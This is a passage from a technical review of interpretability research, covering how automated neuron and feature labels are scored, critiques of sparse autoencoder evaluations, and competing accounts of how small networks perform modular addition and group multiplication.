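Both lists have a 1 in the same three places. Dividing 3 by the number of ones in c gives precision, and dividing it by the number of ones in a gives recall. Another common measure, intersection over union, divides 3 by the eight places where at least one list has a 1, which gives 0.375. People who judge a label by reading only a neuron's top examples are measuring recall, so "animals" gets a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on pets.

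Each check starts with a correct label and damages it. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the ones in c, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random ones until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues passed a measure if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on idealised neurons that match their labels exactly. These are some of the results for real networks:

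| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when labels are extra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, representative texts | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% | Fails |

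Intersection over union, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, also passed. The other measures failed or gave unclear results.

Most failures happen because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, and a damaged label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label's precision drops from 1 to 0.5, but its accuracy drops only from 100 to 99.9 percent, because it still correctly leaves out almost all the texts on which the neuron is silent. Selecting top texts also hides the damage, because a sample of 25 top texts and 25 random ones, as in this study, has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of the 10 wrongly covered texts. Correlation is therefore a sound measure, but OpenAI's choice of texts made it unreliable.

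Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this on neurons whose meaning they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one class. They tested how well each measure separated right labels from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but only 0.66 when it was calculated on top and random texts. They regard the two checks as a minimum, and a measure that passes both could still be poor in other ways. *NeuronScope* (2026), a newer tool for neurons with several meanings, also grades its labels by correlation, so its scores also depend on which texts are used.

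### Cheaper scores and new shortcuts

Researchers now mostly label the learned features of sparse autoencoders. A model can have millions of such features, and simulating each one token by token costs too much. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed two simpler tasks. In detection, a language model reads the label and several whole texts, then picks the texts that should make the feature fire. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the right words are marked. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

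EleutherAI also found that labels written only from top examples were too narrow, and that examples from the whole range of activations produced better labels. But its two tasks don't solve the problem of broad labels. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and it reported results as balanced accuracy, a metric that later failed the extra labels test. When it asked a model to write new texts to fit each label, the feature did not fire on the texts for a significant fraction of labels.

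The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing labels. The site's software cuts each firing text so that the strongest token is usually in the middle. A rule that answers "correct" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. With the marks on silent texts placed at random, the rule still scored 0.880.

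OpenAI's data has a similar weakness. The five top texts come first in each neuron's file, and Chen found that predicting constant firing on those five and none on the rest scores 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't see the order, so it did not use this rule, but a score as high as its own can be reached without knowing which words make a neuron fire. The labels do contain some information, since Chen's score with a different simulator fell from 0.197 to 0.017 when the labels were shuffled among neurons. Chen proposes reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without using the label.

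It is unclear how much such shortcuts distort comparisons between features. Chen compared one simulator's scores on Neuronpedia's cropped texts with its scores on ordinary passages and found similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.73. But rankings can easily change for other reasons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Together these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. With simulation and detection, the ten best features from two random draws of the same collection overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Detection was the most stable method overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. The study covers two models and a single scoring model, but its results are a serious problem for anyone who picks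 features by their scores.

### What labels are still good for

A searchable list of labels gives a researcher somewhere to start, since nobody can read the top texts of 300,000 neurons, let alone millions of features. Huang and colleagues accept using labels as hypotheses to test. A researcher looking for neurons that respond to dates can search for the label, write sentences with and without dates, and measure precision and recall directly. The search can't rule out other neurons, though, because a relevant neuron's label may mention only its strongest examples.

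Some labels have no score, including three on Neuronpedia. Two of them are for the same neuron in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-4 Turbo's label is about names of people and places, and GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player and repeated numerals. The third label, for a different neuron, is GPT-4 Turbo's reply that it had "not enough information" to describe it. Even a high score would not prove much, since features from a random network can also score well.

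A feature that matters because of its effect on the output needs a label that describes that effect, not the input. EleutherAI found one that fired on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it clearly made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The group's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, added intervention scoring, which changes a feature and grades how well a label accounts for the change in the output. This method can explain some features that the input-based methods miss.

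## Dictionary features that look meaningful

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate the concepts that single neurons mix together. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. The directions overlap, but they rarely interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from any given text. Each neuron therefore helps represent many features.

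Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: legal text as the direction (1, 0), French as (0, 1) and poetry as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to legal text and poetry, and the second to French and poetry. If the activation is (3, 4), the text might be a French contract (3 units of legal text and 4 of French) or an English poem (5 units of poetry), and we can't tell which from the activation alone.

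### How an SAE chooses its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength z for every feature in a long list, called a dictionary, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results to rebuild the activation x:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset and m is the number of features, often many times the number of neurons. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise

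loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. In the example, both readings rebuild (3, 4) exactly, so only the penalty differs. It is 7λ for the French contract and 5λ for the poem, so minimizing the sum selects the poem, even if the text was a French contract. The method assumes that the most economical description of an activation also matches the model's own features.

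Several newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK SAEs keep the K strongest features for each activation and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as zero, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

Researchers often report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance:

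explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the SAE) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the SAE's reconstruction gives 29, the explained variance is 0.71. The formula compares only the original and rebuilt activations, so a different dictionary could get the same score. A score of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has found 71 percent of the model's features.

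### What researchers claimed in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. Their best-known features respond to very specific kinds of text. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which one feature fires, and 98 percent of those on which it fires strongly. When they set this feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. An annotator scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature sample scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. When the SAE's output replaced the layer's real activations, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit to its predictions.

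In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) recounts that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Bricken and colleagues had been more careful, explicitly leaving open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

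They had also compared their SAE with one trained on a random network, made by shuffling the entries in each of the model's weight matrices. Many of the random network's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired in recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers could not work out why they fired on some parts and not others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. But they judged this by inspecting the features, and the model had only one layer.

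### Similar scores from a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the comparison with standard scores and larger models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on three kinds of random version:

- All weights replaced by random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained ones.
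- The same replacement, but with the trained word vectors left in place.
- The model's own starting weights, from before any training.

As a control, they also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of "file" got unrelated vectors. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a Llama model label them and grade the labels by fuzzing.

In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The result held in many settings, but in the smallest model, features from random networks scored noticeably lower. On some measures, the starting weights also resembled the trained model less than the replaced weights did, perhaps because the replacement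 preserves the typical size of the trained weights.

The features of trained and random networks differed most clearly in how many different tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and 3 bits for a feature that fires equally on eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was lower and did not rise. The average score didn't reflect this difference.

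A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose a word vector x is a sum of a few underlying features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so only a few features are active, as before. An SAE may therefore find the same features after the random layer as before it. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks may make their outputs look sparser than their inputs. They leave open whether this effect or the preserved structure matters more.

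A label such as "the word 'file'" can be correct for a feature of a random network, but its high score is not evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained models. They cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike rare words, need not be sparse in the input.

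### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the SAEs the right settings, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active per activation. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

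When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features. The other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent, finding the common ones and missing nearly all the rest. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations adds almost nothing to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the dictionary to include it. This is a serious gap for a safety audit, because the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be rare.

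These features are independent of each other and very crowded, which may not be true of the features in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a more elaborate test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of which can occur only when a broader feature is present. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on it. The average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true features matched with them ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These averages aren't comparable with the 7 percent recovery rate, because the SAEs had only 4,096 features each, so each average leaves out at least three quarters of the true ones.

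In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They kept the trained language models and randomised parts of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed a random encoder except for its thresholds. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

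The constrained SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on the main measures. Their labels had an accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Probes that detected a concept from a single feature had an accuracy of 0.69 with constrained SAEs and 0.72 with ordinary ones. On causal editing, constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. An edit in that test might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

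Much of the near match comes from the soft-frozen version, and its rule allows more learning than it may seem to. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests:

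| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

These versions are only half random, since training still adjusts the other part of the SAE. Still, on the probing test, a frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE's score of 0.70 in one setting, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that align with almost any concept by chance. The editing test also trains a selector to pick which features to copy, and I suspect this compensates for many faults in the dictionary.

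The experiment shows that high scores on these evaluations can't show that a dictionary's features are meaningful, because a dictionary kept close to random directions scores nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues describe the experiment as a critique of the evaluations, not a judgment of SAEs. They propose their constrained SAEs as a baseline that any new design should clearly beat.

### A different dictionary from every seed

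Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen rule because they had noticed that ordinary SAEs also keep their decoder directions near the random starting points. If that is typical, two SAEs with different starting points should end up with different features, and Paulo and Belrose found that they often do. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing and both similarities were at least 0.7.

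By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

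Many of the unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its closest partner in the other dictionary fired on an ill-defined mix of characters. Features that several seeds shared scored higher on average, but a researcher who trained one SAE and read its labels could not tell that another run would have produced a different list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

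Older SAEs with the plain sparsity penalty were more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that different seeds shared more than 90 percent of their features. But a stable dictionary isn't necessarily correct, because every run could learn the same wrong features. TopK was less stable than the older design in these experiments, but it recovered far more of the true features than the three alternatives in the synthetic test.

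### Against a plain linear probe

If SAE features match a model's concepts, they should detect those concepts well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They compared probes trained on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations with probes trained on up to 128 selected SAE features. They expected the features to help most when learning is hard, so they also tried very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

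In many of these comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options improved the final result. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the test data was of a different kind from the training data, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe, and the linear probe did better on average.

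A label that seems accurate can still describe a feature too broadly. One feature was labelled as firing on mentions of living rooms, but it responded mainly to the English wording. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire at all on the French phrase.

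Their results also depended on the strength of the comparison. Probes that used SAE features from the last token beat the alternatives on only 2.2 percent of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token in the text, they won on 19.6 percent, but the linear probe was still limited to the last token. Once the competing methods could use every token too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared against a stronger baseline.

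Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a task more closely related to safety, and tested them on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations still scored above 0.999 on these new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

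They also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for new ones. The reconstruction had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for new prompts, and a test on familiar ones would hardly have shown the loss. Partly because of these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority. In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move away from complete reverse-engineering towards methods it can test on concrete tasks.

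Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such probing experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one, because "harmful intent" may be a human category that takes many of the model's own concepts to define. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but one of them replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because people need to detect harmful intent and a linear probe does so easily.

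Marks's objection is right about faithfulness, because a feature could match something the model really uses and still fit a dataset's labels badly. A reader of the DeepMind post suggested a better test, using SAE features to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. The probing results are still good evidence about usefulness, since an inspector who already has labelled examples would do better with the linear probe.

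### Are the metrics at fault?

If random networks and half-random dictionaries score well, the metrics may be too weak to identify good features even when an SAE has found them. One weakness is that label scores are usually averaged regardless of how often each feature fires. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features each fire on one rare pair of words, while a small group of unreadable features does nearly all the reconstruction. If 9,900 features have perfect labels and 100 have useless ones, the average score is 0.99. But if a typical token activates 50 of the unreadable features and one readable feature, only 2 percent of the active features have useful labels. They recommend weighting each score by how often the feature fires.

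Chanin audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and found that two should not be used. Both measure how removing selected features affects a set of probes, and in some settings both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. On synthetic data, one of them also ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the data's true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

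The most reliable evaluation was a probing test based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. On synthetic data, probing scores tended to rise with dictionary quality but soon levelled off near their maximum. Accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the dictionaries differed widely in how well they matched the ground truth.

Small improvements are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the same design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether an SAE recovers the true features. Label scores varied little when Chanin repeated the evaluation on the same SAE, but nobody can check those scores on this synthetic data, because its features have no meaning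 in language.

These findings weaken the case against SAEs as well as the case for them. If an ordinary SAE and a half-random one score the same, their features may be equally poor, or the test may not be able to distinguish them. But problems with the metrics don't explain the low recovery in the synthetic test or the disagreement between seeds, because both results come from comparing feature directions, without labels or probes.

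### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, defend SAEs on different grounds. In the negative studies, researchers chose a concept in advance and asked the SAE to detect it or to steer the model towards it. A probe trained on the raw activations has an advantage at these tasks, because the SAE's reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information than the activations themselves. But a probe needs labelled examples of a concept that its user has already thought of. An SAE instead produces a list of candidate concepts, which researchers can search for ones that predict an outcome, such as which news headlines attract readers.

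Among the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the DeepMind team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The team corrected the data before the main comparison, which meant the linear probe also benefited from what the team had learned from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAE features, including wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but then found that they could do the same with an ordinary linear probe by looking at the texts it scored highest.

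It therefore remains unclear how often SAEs find something that a method that needs less compute would miss. One of the DeepMind researchers now compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest useful groupings without revealing a model's true concepts. That may be enough for a study of headlines, because researchers can check each suggestion against new headlines. Someone auditing the model also needs to know whether the model uses the feature, and would have to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from its label.

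## Modular addition, where the mechanism was worked out in full

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network describes how a small transformer adds two numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so researchers can test the network on all of them and compare it with exact mathematics. The network soon memorised the 30 percent of pairs in its training data but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

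### How the network adds

On a clock, 10 plus 3 is 1, because the hand goes round the circle and starts again. The network similarly turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, in three steps.

1. The vector for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the vector for b contains cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine these values using two identities from trigonometry:

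   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 6. The number 3 is 3/7 of a full turn and 6 is 6/7, so together they make 9/7, which points in the same direction as 2/7. The score for each c is cos(2π(9 − c)/7):

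| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The winner is 2, the remainder of 9 after division by 7.

With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

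### What each piece of evidence rules out

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. They found that the vectors the network uses to represent numbers contain only six frequencies to any noticeable extent, and that later parts of the network use five of them. A network that had only memorised answers would not be expected to concentrate on a few frequencies, so this rules out pure memorisation. But any method that arranges numbers in circles would produce the same pattern.

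Next, they examined the weights between the neurons and the output. Through these weights, the output depends almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain between 93 and 98 percent of the activations' variance. This rules out explanations in which the network keeps a and b separate until the output step.

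Of the layer's 512 neurons, 433 closely fit a formula with a single frequency, which is evidence that the waves were not a product of averaging over the whole layer. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula, the loss (the error that training minimises) rose by only 3 percent.

They used ablation to test whether the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing. This rules out a substantial contribution from a second mechanism, such as leftover memorised answers.

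Finally, Nanda and colleagues followed the mechanism through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network did no better on new pairs, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the general method was already replacing memorised answers. The jump in performance on new pairs came later, while weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution. The mechanism therefore did not appear suddenly at the jump. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when a jump would happen.

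Some details remained open even for this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) used a simpler network without attention to study precisely how neurons that each have one frequency combine into an exact method.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks may add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They concluded that a network with ordinary attention used the method described above, which they named the Clock. Another network, whose attention they fixed to give every token equal weight, seemed to use a different method, which they called the Pizza.

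The Pizza method also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. If the two points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores shrink:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

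With p = 7 and k = 1, both 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 give 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. A network can compensate by using several circles, because points that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of answers right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

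Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near 1 if the right answer's score doesn't depend on a − b and near 0 if it depends almost entirely on a − b. It was 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the outputs, but the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Someone who had never thought of the Pizza method might have accepted the Clock formula as a fair fit. Both methods also need circles, which only 34 percent of the one-layer networks in the study had. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for future work.

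Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that there are two algorithms. They downloaded the same two networks and examined the inputs to the neurons, grouped by frequency. In both networks the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected if the network simply adds the two points, which is how the Pizza begins. Hundreds of newly trained networks, with either kind of attention, gave nearly the same result. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the second step in the account of the original network also needs revising. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks at a more abstract level. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the frequencies together leave only one.

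The dispute is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. The two networks share a first step, but their outputs depend on a − b to very different degrees. Researchers still use that difference, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for its networks. The argument for a single algorithm also makes assumptions about the learned number vectors, and it is unclear whether those assumptions hold for networks without circles.

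### Two accounts of group multiplication

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which any two combine to make another. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 ways of reordering five objects are another, because one reordering followed by a second gives a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to predict the third from the first two. They concluded that these networks use a general form of the method for addition, with matrices in place of angles. The network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and scores every candidate by how well it matches the product. Scores computed this way from two sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the outputs, and ablations supported the account.

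Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which sorted the reorderings into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every reordering that moves object 1 to position 5. In their account, neurons test whether the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset, and 25 such tests are enough to identify it. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices. They also proved that counting shared cosets would produce the kind of correlation that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence of matrix multiplication.

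Stander and colleagues then tested predictions of the coset account on 128 networks. A neuron adds one value for each of the two reorderings, and the two values should cancel out when the combined reordering is in the coset. Flipping the sign of one value should therefore ruin the network, while flipping both should have no effect. Accuracy was 0 percent with one sign flipped and 100 percent with both flipped.

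Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that these results were not decisive. They repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using cosets in this way, and the results went in the same direction. They argue that both earlier teams described single neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of vectors from the set. Such a neuron has both properties that the earlier teams noticed. The account also explains why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first set and 100 for the second.

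### Matching every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions, which they call axioms, for accepting an explanation of this kind. They write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. They also need a translation from the network's activations to the program's values, and another in the opposite direction. The following must then hold for all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

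- When both start from the same input, their values match after every step.
- Each step of the program also gives a matching value when it starts from the network's own previous activations.
- The network's answer stays the same when the program takes over all the steps up to any point.
- The answer also stays the same when the program takes over any single step.

The conditions cover sequences of steps because errors that are harmless in one step can add up over several. Nanda and colleagues had tested single steps but not sequences. Palumbo and colleagues tested both on the modulo 113 network and found no mismatches, which puts ε below 0.000335 with 95 percent confidence.

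However, this result depends on which values count as a match, because sines and cosines vary continuously. For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, ε rose to 1, so the middle step failed on essentially every input. The explanation is therefore accurate about the network's answers but only loosely so about its internal values. Another explanation with different middle values might also pass the looser test.

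Their second example is a two-layer network that decides whether ten either-or conditions on five true-or-false variables can all hold at once. They described its important neurons in two ways. The simpler description mismatched the neurons on 31 percent of inputs, and the more detailed one on 18 percent. But when they replaced the network's steps with each description, the simpler one changed only 0.3 percent of the final answers, compared with 1.3 percent for the detailed one. Testing only the final answers would therefore have favoured the simpler description, even though it fits the neurons worse.

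### Explanations that shorten a proof

Another standard is how much work an explanation saves in proving a network's accuracy. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the longest. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of those runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) therefore grades an explanation by whether it leads to a short proof of a tight lower bound on accuracy, meaning one close to the true accuracy.

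The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculate by how much the right answer wins. They then calculate how far the real network could depart from the ideal one. If the right answer wins by 5 points and the departure can cost it at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the departure could cost it 6, the proof guarantees nothing for that input. Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects:

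| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
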